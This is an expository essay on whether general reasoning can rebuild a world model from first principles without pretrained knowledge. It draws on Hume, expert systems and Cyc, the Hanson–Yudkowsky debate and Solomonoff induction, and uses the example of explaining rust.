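# Can general reasoning rebuild a world model from first principles, or does it need the knowledge of pretraining?

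## The question and what would settle it

A world model is an internal representation that a system can use to predict what will happen and what its own actions would change. People use theirs to predict, for instance, that stepping in front of a moving train would be dangerous, without having to try it (the example is from Quanta Magazine). Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, seem to have at least a partial world model, which they acquired mostly from a huge amount of human writing. Researchers disagree about whether a reasoner needs to start with such broad knowledge. Those who take the knowledge-first view think it must absorb background knowledge, from everyday physics upward, before it can apply lessons from one domain to another. Those who take the reasoning-first view think a good enough reasoner could rebuild that knowledge from a few general principles and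 a modest amount of observation.

### Terms

Suppose a mind that knows no chemistry has to explain why iron rusts. Its *general reasoning* consists of methods of inference, search and hypothesis testing that apply across subjects, such as noticing that an iron gate turns brown after wet weather, listing what else wet weather brings, and changing one thing at a time. Its *background knowledge* is whatever it knew about the world beforehand. Knowing about gases would help here, even if the mind had never been told about rust. *First principles* are a small set of general assumptions or laws, such as the conservation of matter, from which it tries to derive other claims.

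The mind also needs a *prior*, which is how plausible it takes each hypothesis to be before it sees the data. For example, it might consider two hypotheses about rust, that iron decays from within, as fruit does, or that it takes something up from the air. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of a hypothesis after the evidence is proportional to its prior plausibility multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. A rusted nail, with all its flakes, weighs more than the clean nail did, which is strong evidence that iron takes something up from the air. But a mind that gave this hypothesis a prior of zero would still rule it out, because zero times anything is zero. If the mind later suspects that a candle under a glass goes out because it too has used up something in the air, that is *transfer*, which means using what it learned in one domain to do better in another.

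*Pretraining* is the first and largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Reinforcement learning* is training by trial and error, in which the system receives a reward for good results. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes how language models typically go through both, in that order. This order makes the models difficult to use as evidence, because the pretraining text explains rust many times over, and a model that gives the right answer may have recalled it rather than worked it out. Researchers call the presence of test answers in the training data *contamination*.

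"World model" has no settled technical meaning. Zhu counts any learned representation that captures enough of an environment's structure, state or dynamics to support understanding, prediction or decisions. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, starts from a narrower core, in which a model predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Formally, it estimates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. The survey also warns that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how lifelike its generated images look, while a reinforcement learning researcher asks whether an agent does better with it. The predictive sense is the one that matters in the case of rust, where the mind should be able to say what will happen to the gate if someone paints it.

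Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) proved in *General agents need world models* that, under certain conditions, a capable reasoner cannot do without a world model. They considered agents that pursue goals with several steps in sequence, and assumed only that an agent's chance of success stays within a fixed proportion of the best possible. Their algorithm gives such an agent a series of either-or goals. Each choice shows which of the two the agent is more likely to reach, and from enough of these choices the algorithm reconstructs an approximation to P(s′ | s, a). The approximation improves as the agent becomes more reliable or pursues goals with more steps.

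The proof assumes a finite, fully observed world whose rules never change, and an agent that looks only one step ahead doesn't need a world model. The proof applies however the agent was trained, so it supports neither view. An agent that can plan a rust-free bridge has a model of rust, but it may have learned that model from books or from experiments with nails in jars.

### Three versions of the question

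The answer depends on how much the mind may look at, and people who speak of "first principles" often leave that open.

In the strictest version of the question, the reasoner may observe nothing. Hume (1748), in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, argued that such a reasoner learns nothing about what causes what. He distinguished matters of fact from relations of ideas, such as that three times five is half of thirty. Thought alone can establish relations of ideas because denying them leads to contradiction, whereas denying a matter of fact never does. When one billiard ball rolls towards another, we can conceive of a hundred outcomes by reason alone, such as both balls stopping, the first rolling back or the second flying off sideways. Hume held that even Adam, with perfect rational faculties from his first moment, could not have worked out that water would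 drown him just from seeing that it is clear and runs freely. Nor could anyone predict rust from the look of clean iron alone.

This seems right, and the reasoning-first side can concede it without losing much. But people sometimes present a different task as if it were this one, giving a mind the laws of physics and asking it to derive the existence of rust without observing it. The laws already give that mind observations in a highly compressed form. Hume made this point about mechanics when he argued that geometry helps us apply a law of motion, but that we discover the law itself through experience.

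In the next version, the mind gets a few observations: a rusty gate, a rust-free knife from a dry drawer, and a nail from a pond. Its conclusions now depend on its prior and on how many hypotheses each observation excludes. Hume's argument about Adam no longer rules out success, though he went on to doubt that reasoning justifies even inferring future cases from past ones.

The most generous version allows free experiment and withholds only the human record. The mind has iron, water, jars and time, but no library or teacher. Allowing experiment is a large concession. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes observing correlations, predicting the results of an action, and reasoning about what would have happened had things been different. At the gate, rain, cold and rust arrive together, so a mind that can only watch may never learn whether rain or cold causes the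 rust. With jars, it can put one nail in dry air, another in boiled water under a layer of oil, and a third in ordinary water open to the air. Only the third rusts much, so rusting needs both water and something in the air. Adam could have learned about drowning in the same way, by holding a beetle under water in a bucket.

### What a learner starts with

Even the free experimenter starts with something built in. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes (revised 2026) says that a system learns from scratch if its outputs are useless at first and become useful only through learning. A neural network with random initial weights (the numbers that training adjusts) meets this definition, as does a blank flash drive. Byrnes distinguishes this from being a blank slate, because the engineer, or evolution in the case of the brain, still supplies rules for changing the connections, rules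 for producing outputs from what has been learned, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning. These can be complicated. Byrnes would still say that the brain's cortex learns from scratch if fifty thousand parts of it ran fifty thousand different learning algorithms.

Every learner's built-in structure gives it an *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some hypotheses to others that fit the data equally well. A mind that expects matter to come in a few kinds that combine in fixed ways already assumes part of chemistry, although no list of its training data would show this.

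So a system that learns "from scratch" lacks certain data, but its makers may have built other things into it. Communications of the ACM reports that successors of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned without human data or prior knowledge except the rules of the game, and eventually without even the rules. The rules completely describe how the world of Go works, so the earlier successors started with substantial knowledge. Claims that humans learn from little data should also account for the experience of infancy. By Byrnes's count, a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds of it.

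### Four parts of a world model

An argument that works for one part of a world model can fail for another.

General laws are the best case for the reasoning-first view. There are few of them and they hold everywhere, so almost any observation bears on them. Conservation of mass is one, and the nail on the scales gives some evidence for it. Morrison, writing on emergence in physics, says the physicist Steven Weinberg assumes that relatively few laws will give us all the information we need about the constituents of matter and the systems they make up.

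Rusting is one of the regularities that follow from the laws, but deriving such regularities can take an immense amount of work. In *More Is Different*, the physicist Philip Anderson (1972) accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws but denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct the universe. His best example is superconductivity, the disappearance of electrical resistance in some metals at low temperatures. Physicists took thirty years to explain it after they had every fundamental law they needed. They had also already seen it in the laboratory, and explaining a known phenomenon is easier than predicting an unseen one.

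A thirty-year delay does not prove impossibility, and a faster reasoner might shorten it. Anderson's deeper reason for doubt was that some properties, such as the definite shape of a large atomic nucleus, become exact only in the limit of infinitely many particles. To derive such a property from the laws, a physicist would first have to do the calculation for an imaginary system of unlimited size, and then carry the answer over to a real one. In practice, physicists relied on everyday intuition about solid objects. He added that an intelligent creature made of gas, living on Jupiter, might find an ordinary crystal more baffling than superfluid helium. Which regularities seem obvious depends on what the thinker grew up among, which supports the knowledge-first side.

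Accidental facts are facts that the laws of nature leave open, such as the course of a river, the location of ore, or the year a bridge was last painted. Laplace's ideal intelligence, in the 1820 passage that The Wire quotes, had to know all the forces in nature and also the position of everything in the universe at a given moment. Without the positions, it could not find the river. Someone has to observe such facts or read a report by somebody who did. The knowledge-first view is right about them, but this does little to support it, because a reasoner with a map can look up a river.

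There are also many such facts, and they keep changing. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed hold what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* summarises it as the view that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent must keep updating its approximations. Sutton, a leading advocate of learning from experience, evidently does not expect anyone to derive a finished world model.

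Practical skills are a separate case, because someone may know all the chemistry of rust and still seal a jar badly. Zhu distinguishes a policy, the rule by which an agent chooses its actions, from a model that predicts. The two are closely related, since a theorem by Richens and colleagues shows that enough skill at long tasks implies a predictive model. But working out on paper how to do something does not give someone the skill to do it, which usually takes practice or a demonstration to copy.

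### What the knowledge-first view has to show

The strongest version of the knowledge-first view holds that reasoning is good at choosing among hypotheses but poor at supplying them. A mind that has never encountered a gas will not consider an invisible component of the air as a possible cause. The missing idea usually comes by analogy from another subject, and breadth matters because nobody can say beforehand which subject that will be. Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum called this the breadth hypothesis. Engineering practice also favours this view, since developers pretrain language models on existing knowledge before training them by trial and error. Zhu remarks that learning effective behaviour from scratch by trial and error may be prohibitively expensive. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, many researchers at Anthropic and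 OpenAI, and some at Google DeepMind, still expect substantial progress from language models.

To show that a system needs pretrained knowledge to rebuild a world model, researchers would have to remove that knowledge, hold reasoning ability, computation and the chance to experiment fixed, and then observe failure. The success of systems that have the knowledge is not enough, because systems without it might also succeed. The test is hard to run on language models. In *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han and colleagues (2025) tested models on algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages and found that their reasoning transferred poorly. They suspect that reasoning and knowledge are coupled in these models. If so, leaving out pretraining removes both, and either loss could cause the failure.

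*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) tests whether a model can make up later for something missing from its pretraining, which is roughly the experiment needed here. It varied the stage of training at which a model saw examples of reasoning. Including them in pretraining brought an average gain of 19%, and later fine-tuning on such examples could not fully make up for their absence, even with more data. However, the models had missed practice in reasoning rather than facts about the world, and they had further examples to learn from, whereas the mind in the rust case has a laboratory.

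The claim about breadth needs a separate comparison, between a reasoner given a short course on metals, water and gases and another given the same course plus cookery, sailing, medicine and a good deal of history. If both explain rust equally well, then a reasoner needs only the relevant facts, and a broad education is just a safe way of making sure it has them. If the less educated reasoner does worse, the claim holds only if it cannot catch up with a feasible amount of time and effort, such as a week of experiments with the jars.

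### What the reasoning-first view has to show

Those who think general reasoning can rebuild a world model can argue that people produced everything in the textbooks by observing, guessing and testing, so a sufficiently good reasoner should be able to do it again, perhaps with fewer mistakes. Inherited knowledge can also get in the way. Han and colleagues give the example of asking a model to write Python code in which counting starts at one. Many pretrained models still count from zero, as Python normally does, despite the instruction. Han and colleagues propose teaching reasoning by reinforcement learning from scratch instead of next-word prediction. Andrej Karpathy has a similar but more moderate idea, a "cognitive core" that keeps a model's ability to reason but drops most of its memorised facts.

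David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence to build a superintelligence that "self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge", as The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round* quotes him. His investors go further. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin promise "No pre-training. No imitation" and ask readers to imagine a machine that derives the laws of physics from first principles. Their post is a sales pitch, published on the website of Sequoia, which has invested in the company. The $5 billion valuation that Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* likewise reflects what investors expect.

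Huang and Lin's "first principles" allow observation. Their machine learns from the consequences of its actions in what they call "a world built to teach it", so it belongs to the free-experiment version of the question. If the builders of that world write a simulator in which iron rusts, they have put their own knowledge of chemistry into it, and a learner that recovers that chemistry has rebuilt less than it appears to have.

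A convincing demonstration would begin by listing everything the learner started with: its architecture, its learning rules, its rewards, any simulator, and every text it has seen. An ordinary language model cannot meet this condition for rust. The learner's world model must then predict correctly in cases it did not train on. If it has seen nails only in fresh water, it should predict what salt does, or what happens in a sealed jar once the rusting has used up the oxygen.

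The learner must build its model with a feasible number of observations and a feasible amount of computation and time. On this point the argument from history weakens the claim it is meant to support, because humanity needed thousands of years and a very large number of people. Finally, what the learner works out in one domain must help it in a second. A learner that has mastered rust should need noticeably fewer experiments to understand a burning candle. If it needs just as many, it has built only a model of rust, and the claim that general reasoning can rebuild a model of the world remains untested.

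## Hand-built AI and the case for broad knowledge

Many early researchers in artificial intelligence put their hopes in general reasoning. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the General Problem Solver, a program that kept its method separate from any particular problem. The method, *means-ends analysis*, was to compare the present situation with the goal, pick a difference between the two, and look up an action that reduced differences of that kind. If the action wasn't possible yet, the program took the missing condition as a new goal and applied the same method to it.

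A later version solved a puzzle in which a monkey is in a room with a box, and some bananas hang out of its reach. The monkey lacks the bananas, and grasping them would fix that, but it can grasp them only from the top of the box, with the box directly below them. The box is by the window, so moving it becomes a goal. The monkey can move the box by pushing it, but has to stand beside it first, and the monkey is at the door. Walking to the box removes that difference. The program now plans for the monkey to walk to the box, push it under the bananas, climb up and grasp them.

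The method works on any puzzle in this form, but a person has to translate the puzzle first. The programmers supplied all the physics of the monkey's world by listing the possible situations, the actions and their conditions, and which action reduces which difference. They also ranked the differences by difficulty, since otherwise the monkey might climb the box before pushing it.

This made the program hard to extend. When the lists give poor guidance, the program has to search, and the search grows exponentially with the length of the plan. With four possible actions at each step, there are about a trillion plans of twenty steps. Good lists cut the search down, but nobody can write them out in full for everyday life. Newell and Simon illustrated the method with a father taking his son to nursery school. The difference to be reduced is distance, and a car reduces distance. But the father's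 car won't start because it needs a new battery, so he has to go to a repair shop, which has batteries. A general method can use these facts but has to be given them.

### Expert systems and the knowledge principle

Edward Feigenbaum and his colleagues at Stanford tried building specialists' knowledge into programs. Their program Dendral worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) lists how many candidate structures remained for a compound with the formula C20H43N as Dendral received each kind of knowledge.

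| Knowledge added | Candidates remaining |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Valences (how many bonds each atom forms) | 14,715,814 |
| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| First principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

First principles removed only about a sixth of the candidates then left, but that figure may understate their value. Each kind of knowledge could remove only the candidates that earlier kinds had missed, and valence is a general principle too. The last row also combines knowledge with observation, because the NMR rules came with new measurements of the molecule. The figures do show that Dendral needed very little search once it had the chemists' rules.

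Other expert systems followed the same pattern. Mycin, which gave medical advice, and R1, which the computer maker DEC used from 1981, had simple reasoning methods that worked through their rules exhaustively. According to Lenat and Feigenbaum, many useful tasks needed only 50 to 1,000 if-then rules to reach the level of a competent practitioner. They concluded that a system performs well at a complex task mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task, and they called this the *knowledge principle*.

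Their explanation was that much knowledge is the stored result of earlier searches, and storing a result takes far less work than searching again. This is why most people know about electricity without having flown a kite in a thunderstorm. The explanation also partly supports the reasoning-first view, because somebody did the original search without a stored result. A reasoner in that position isn't necessarily stuck, but it may have to do a great deal of searching.

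Lenat and Feigenbaum also argued that a reasoner must know something about a problem before it can state it, because it has to decide which distinctions to represent and which to ignore. For the monkey, the programmers had already decided that the position of the box mattered and its colour didn't.

### The breadth hypothesis

Expert systems worked well within their subject but failed absurdly just outside it. Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin disease program that diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They also described a factory where someone accidentally drills a hole through the base plate of a milling machine. Most people would realise that the machine can still handle large parts, but that small ones might fall through. A scheduling program that represents the machine only as free or busy can't infer this, however good it is at scheduling.

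Analogy with distant fields is half of their *breadth hypothesis*. The other half is that a problem solver in an unexpected situation often has to fall back on more general knowledge. An engineer facing an unfamiliar faulty circuit might first try her general knowledge of electronics. If that fails, she might think of water pipes and look for the electrical equivalent of a leak, or remember that machines sometimes work again after being hit.

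Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that analogy works because the world contains a moderate number of kinds of cause. If every event had its own kind of cause, most similarities would be coincidences, and if there were only two or three kinds, finding a shared one would tell the engineer very little. They offered no experiments to test whether people actually find such distant analogies.

They admitted having less evidence for this hypothesis than for the knowledge principle. Some of it came from language. In the sentence "I saw the Statue of Liberty flying over New York", a reader can't tell from the grammar who is flying and has to know something about statues and air travel.

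The rest came from two of Lenat's own programs. AM began with about a hundred simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred rules of thumb for finding interesting new ones. It rediscovered prime numbers, among other things, and then stopped finding interesting concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, ran for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields and stalled as well. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that the programs stalled because they had started with little knowledge, and learning is slow when the learner knows little.

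Lenat had earlier explained the failure differently. AM represented concepts as short Lisp programs. Small changes to such programs often produce other meaningful mathematical functions, but small changes to rules of thumb written in the same way mostly produce nonsense. On this account, AM did well at first because its format suited mathematics, and common-sense knowledge would not have prevented its later failure. The failure is therefore at least as good evidence for the importance of architecture as for the importance of broad knowledge.

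### Naive physics

In the late 1970s, Patrick Hayes proposed a starting point for building common sense into a system in his "Naive Physics Manifesto". He wanted researchers to write down, in formal logic, what ordinary people know about objects, space, movement, liquids and so on. This knowledge is different from textbook physics. A person who sees a cup tip over expects the coffee to spread across the table and drip off the edge, without solving any equations of fluid flow.

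Hayes thought that researchers had learned little from toy worlds like the monkey's room, because a few convenient rules are enough there. He wanted a description broad enough that the concepts would constrain one another. For example, what the system knows about liquids has to fit what it knows about containers, which has to fit what it knows about surfaces and holes. He also advised against rushing to write a working program, since people would be tempted to take shortcuts to make that one program work.

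This is a nearly pure form of the knowledge-first view, with everyday physics as the foundation for the rest. The proposal assumes that people can state what they know about coffee and that a computer can make useful predictions by deducing consequences from those statements. In 1987 Drew McDermott, who had worked in this tradition himself, attacked the second assumption, arguing that little everyday reasoning is deduction.

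### Cyc

In 1984, Lenat began building Cyc, a much larger collection of common sense, at a research consortium in Austin, Texas. He and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would first write a large body of knowledge by hand. Once the system knew enough, it would learn faster by reading. After it had caught up with human knowledge, it would continue learning by doing its own research.

They expected the first stage to take about a decade, two hundred person-years and $50 million, and to produce just under a million "frames", each describing one concept. They based the frame count on several rough estimates. An encyclopedia of 30,000 articles, at 30 frames an article, gives 900,000. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's guess that people form four lasting memories an hour from birth to adulthood gives about the same number.

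Lenat's team went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. When they read that a smelter consumes coke to turn ore into metal, they recorded that coke and ore must be worth less than the metal, then generalised this to the products of commercial processes. Hayes would have wanted a deeper theory of water, for example, while Lenat's team wanted everything that writers took for granted when they mentioned water. Lenat's (1995) progress report, *CYC*, gives examples of this knowledge: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

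General rules saved much of the work. To tell Cyc that no mouse is a moose, and likewise for every other pair of animals, the team needed only a classification of animals and the rule that two groups don't overlap unless one contains the other. But exceptions required more work. *Unfortunately, Not All Facts Are So Clear-Cut*, on Afflictor, quotes a Nautilus article by David Auerbach that gives the example of cats having four legs. Some cats have lost a leg, so the rule has to say "most cats" and allow for injuries, and a very large number of other rules need similar changes. Auerbach reported that after more than 25 years Cyc had 5 million assertions, and that Lenat thought it would need 100 million to reason like a person.

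Later counts are higher. WIRED's *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) reported 15 million rules. Liu's *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, put the total at 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years over four decades. By Liu's totals, the project took ten times the forecast labour and four times the forecast money, before adjusting for inflation. The rule counts are harder to compare with the forecast because one frame can hold many rules.

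Cyc found customers. WIRED reported that Goldman Sachs used it to monitor its computer systems and that, according to a document leaked by Edward Snowden, the US National Security Agency had used it to look for terrorist threats in international communications. The Cleveland Clinic used it to find patients for clinical studies. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) says doctors could type a request for patients who had bacteria after a particular heart operation, and the system was meant to explain why it had chosen each one. But Lucid, the company selling Cyc, had to add new information and build a new interface for this job. Ordinary expert systems are built the same way, so it's hard to tell whether Cyc's everyday knowledge contributed anything.

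The second stage never succeeded. Liu, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), writes that Lenat repeatedly predicted an imminent breakthrough, after which Cyc would learn by reading and run scientific experiments by itself, but that the breakthrough never came. Liu also says the company's secrecy made matters worse. The secrecy also makes the record harder to interpret, because outsiders could seldom check what Cyc could do.

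Some researchers still want a successor to Cyc. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (October 2025) wrote that the old goal of a comprehensive, multi-purpose knowledge resource persists. Their judgement about what AI needs doesn't depend on Cyc having worked.

### Did Cyc lack content or architecture?

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith had criticized the plan early, in "The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia", his 1991 reply to a longer version of Lenat and Feigenbaum's paper. He objected that they had gone from very general claims about intelligence to a practical plan for entering facts without addressing the difficult questions in between, such as how a statement inside a computer comes to be about anything. He thought that meaning depends on how a system uses its representations and on its place in the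 world it acts in. An encyclopedia works because its readers already know how to use its statements and already act in the world those statements describe.

Cyc might contain the statement that iron rusts in damp air, for instance, and still be unable to recognise a rusty gate. Lenat and Feigenbaum accepted that their approach did not handle perception and movement well. They planned to describe these activities in enough detail for Cyc to reason about people who perform them. Smith's objection also applies to that description, because it would only add more statements.

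In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a similar dispute while debating whether an AI might suddenly improve itself far beyond everyone else. The answer depends partly on whether intelligence comes from a few insights about design or from a large amount of content. A later review, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* ("FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for the sudden leap), quotes Hanson's defence of Cyc. Hanson accepted the lesson Lenat drew from Eurisko, that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

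Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained hardly any knowledge. He proposed replacing all its English names with random symbols and seeing what it could still do. The chess program Deep Blue would play just as well after this, whereas Cyc might keep some understanding of the number four. According to Hanson, Yudkowsky also thought it much better for a system to generate specific knowledge from general principles than to be told a lot of it. Hanson doubted that Lenat would disagree.

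Hanson answered that people couldn't hold a conversation either if someone replaced every word they heard with a random symbol. Another reply borrows an idea from cryptography. One statement relating symbol 1757 to symbol 1759 could mean almost anything. But if thousands of statements connect symbol 1757 with the symbols for slit pupils, purring and mice, and those symbols appear in many other statements, fewer interpretations fit.

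Language models have since made this second reply more convincing. A model trained only on text receives words as arbitrary numbers. If someone renumbered the vocabulary consistently before training, the model would learn just as much. So relations among symbols can carry a lot of usable knowledge, given enough of them and a good way to learn from them. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc wasn't promising, but his test doesn't explain why.

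Hanson had also predicted that if knowing a lot was as important as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM whose predictions were better* notes that modern systems have no need to do so, and credits Yudkowsky with the better prediction on Cyc. By 2011 Hanson allowed that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format, but he still expected the abilities of future AIs to come mainly from vast content and computing power. The review credits Hanson on computing power, because Yudkowsky had thought a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as capable as a human's. One commenter would have credited Hanson on human content as well, since the leading systems relied so heavily on imitating human experts.

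### Breadth by another route

Cyc combined broad knowledge with hand-written logic and very little ability to learn. Any of these could have caused its failure, so the failure doesn't show that broad knowledge is unhelpful. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) agrees wholeheartedly with Lenat that an AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world, and treats how to encode it as a separate question.

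Lenat's team wrote the knowledge by hand because, as Lenat explained, nobody prints statements as obvious as "you have to be awake to eat", even in books for children. Yet language models picked up a great deal of this knowledge from ordinary text, which implies it without stating it. In millions of stories, for example, characters wake up and then have breakfast. Lenat's team had looked for the same unstated assumptions in an encyclopedia and written them out one at a time, whereas a model absorbs them by learning to predict the next word.

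This counts against a central part of Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan. They thought a system couldn't reach the point of learning from reading through learning alone, so people would have to build the first large store of knowledge by hand. Language models start with random weights and no such store. They learn slowly at first, as Lenat and Feigenbaum would have expected, but developers compensated with far more text and computation than anyone had in 1987.

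This is some encouragement for the reasoning-first side, because a general learning method worked without hand-written common sense. But the knowledge still came from centuries of human writing. The knowledge-first side can point out that AI became much more versatile once it had broad knowledge, but more data, more computation and better learning methods came at the same time.

None of these projects tested a strong reasoner without broad knowledge. The General Problem Solver lacked that knowledge, but it was also a weak reasoner with very little computing power, and it couldn't run experiments. If Lenat and Feigenbaum were right that knowledge is largely the stored results of search, a better reasoner might be able to repeat the search. How much work the search would take depends on how many hypotheses the reasoner has to consider and how many of them each observation rules out.

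## What the mathematics of induction allows

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a general method for predicting the next observation in a sequence, starting with no knowledge of any subject. Its total error stays below a fixed limit, even over an endless sequence, if some computer program describes the process behind the observations. This result is the strongest formal support for the view that general reasoning can rebuild a world model from first principles.

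To use the method, the mind in the rust case first has to write its observations as a string of zeros and ones. Suppose it looks at a knife in a drawer every morning and writes 0 if the blade is clean and 1 if it is rusty. After ten clean mornings it has ten zeros. Its hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program fits the observations if its output begins with the same string. A program that prints zeros forever fits, and so does one that prints ten zeros and then ones.

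Each program gets a weight of 2^−L, where L is its length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for every bit. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives short Python programs for both of these hypotheses, and the one that switches is longer because it has to count to ten. If the programs were 10 and 25 bits long, the shorter one would have 2^15 times the weight of the longer one, or about 33,000 times.

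To predict the eleventh morning, the mind compares the total weight of the fitting programs that print 0 next with the total weight of those that print 1. If the knife is rusty, the mind drops every program that printed 0 and repeats the procedure with the rest.

### The bound on error

Suppose chance plays no part and the shortest program for the string the mind will see has K bits. The programs start with a total weight of at most 1, as long as no program is the beginning of another. Whenever the mind predicts the wrong bit, the programs that printed that bit drop out, and they held at least half of the remaining weight. After n mistakes, the remaining programs therefore have a total weight of at most 2^−n. But the shortest program for the string never drops out, and its weight is 2^−K, so n can't be larger than K. If K is 8,000, the mind makes at most 8,000 mistakes, however long it continues.

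Most real processes involve some chance, so Solomonoff proved a more general result in 1978. Let M be the probability that the mind gives to a 1 at some step, and let μ be the true probability. The squared error at that step is (M − μ)². If the mind says 60% when the true chance is 50%, for example, the squared error is 0.01. *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) states the theorem as follows:

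expected total of (M − μ)² over all steps ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

Here K, the Kolmogorov complexity of the process, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Since ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35, a process with a K of 8,000 allows a total squared error of about 2,800. This total covers an infinite number of predictions, so the errors must eventually become very small.

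This result is a special case of a more general one. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) shows that for any list of hypotheses that includes the true one, a similar measure of total error is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Halving that weight raises the limit by only 0.69, so a mind that at first thinks the truth very implausible can still learn it with fairly little total error. If the weight is zero, though, there is no limit on the error.

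The proof helps the reasoning-first side because it doesn't depend on the subject. The limit on error depends on the length of the shortest description of the process, and the laws of physics seem to have short descriptions. The idea that a superintelligence might guess general relativity from a falling apple relies on this kind of reasoning.

But K measures the whole process that produces the observations, and that process usually involves more than general laws. A program that predicts rust on a particular gate has to contain facts about the gate and the local weather, or treat them as chance. The limit is therefore more useful for general laws than for accidental facts. It also doesn't restrict when the errors happen, so the mind could predict well for years and then make a series of mistakes when someone moves the gate to the seaside.

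Background knowledge fits into the theory as earlier data. If the mind reads a chemistry textbook before it looks at the knife, the textbook becomes the first part of its string. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that, apart from some correction terms, the complexity of the true process given everything the mind has already seen limits future errors. A good textbook makes this complexity much smaller. So in this theory background knowledge helps, as the knowledge-first side claims, but other observations could replace it.

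### The cost of the search

Nobody can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly. Some programs run for a long time without printing anything, and the mind can't always tell whether such a program will ever print the next bit. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can answer this kind of question for every program. As the mind runs more programs for longer, its predictions will approach the correct values. Leike and Hutter (2015) call this property limit computability in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. But the mind has no general way of knowing how close its current prediction is.

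Even if every program stopped quickly, there would be too many to test. There are about 2^K programs of K bits, so an exhaustive search takes about 2^K steps. At 100 bits, a computer that tested a billion billion programs a second would need about 40,000 years. At 8,000 bits, the number of programs has more than 2,400 digits.

The same factor appears in a related method of searching for solutions. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, consider tasks where a checker can recognise a correct answer, such as proving a theorem. A solver could try every possible proof without having studied mathematics. Leonid Levin and Solomonoff showed that a universal solver needs at most 2^L times as long as the best specialised program for the task, where L is the length of that program.

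Past data can reduce this time. Achille and Soatto prove that the logarithm of the largest possible speed-up equals the amount of information that the past data share with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time, so twenty shared bits can make the search about a million times faster. This is a better formal argument for the knowledge-first view than Lenat and Feigenbaum had, and it agrees with their idea that knowledge is the stored result of earlier searches. Achille and Soatto add that the complexity of whatever produced the data limits the speed-up, so past data can help more in a complicated world than in a simple one.

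A blind search takes about 2^K tries, but scientists don't usually search blindly. Suppose the correct hypothesis about rust has 100 bits, and the mind can build it in ten steps of 10 bits, each of which improves its predictions. For example, "rust needs water" predicts better than no hypothesis, and "rust needs water and air" predicts better still. The mind then has to try about 1,000 possibilities at each step, or about 10,000 in total, instead of 10^30.

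This works only if partly correct hypotheses predict better than completely wrong ones. They don't for a well-designed secret code, where a key that is right in all but one place produces the same nonsense as a random key. The history of chemistry suggests that partly correct hypotheses about nature usually do predict better, since people made useful steel long before anyone knew about electrons. But no theorem guarantees this, and a good reasoner could still get stuck where the next useful idea is far from anything it has already thought of.

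### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In Python, printing zeros forever takes less code than printing ten zeros followed by ones. But someone could design a language in which "ten zeros, then ones" is a single instruction, and a mind using that language would expect a one after ten zeros. Neth calls machines that use such languages "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's colour "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone has already observed them and blue otherwise. Whether green is a simpler idea than grue also depends on which terms the language treats as basic.

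Solomonoff's supporters reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. Any universal language can simulate any other with a translator, so changing the language changes K by at most the length of the translator. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a mind with an unsuitable language might make up to 1,000 more mistakes.

This hardly matters over an endless sequence. But a mind that has seen only a rusty gate, a clean knife and a nail from a pond has very little data, so its language could determine what it concludes. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* states that reasonable machines have translators of reasonable length. That is probably true of the languages programmers use, but it doesn't define what makes a machine reasonable.

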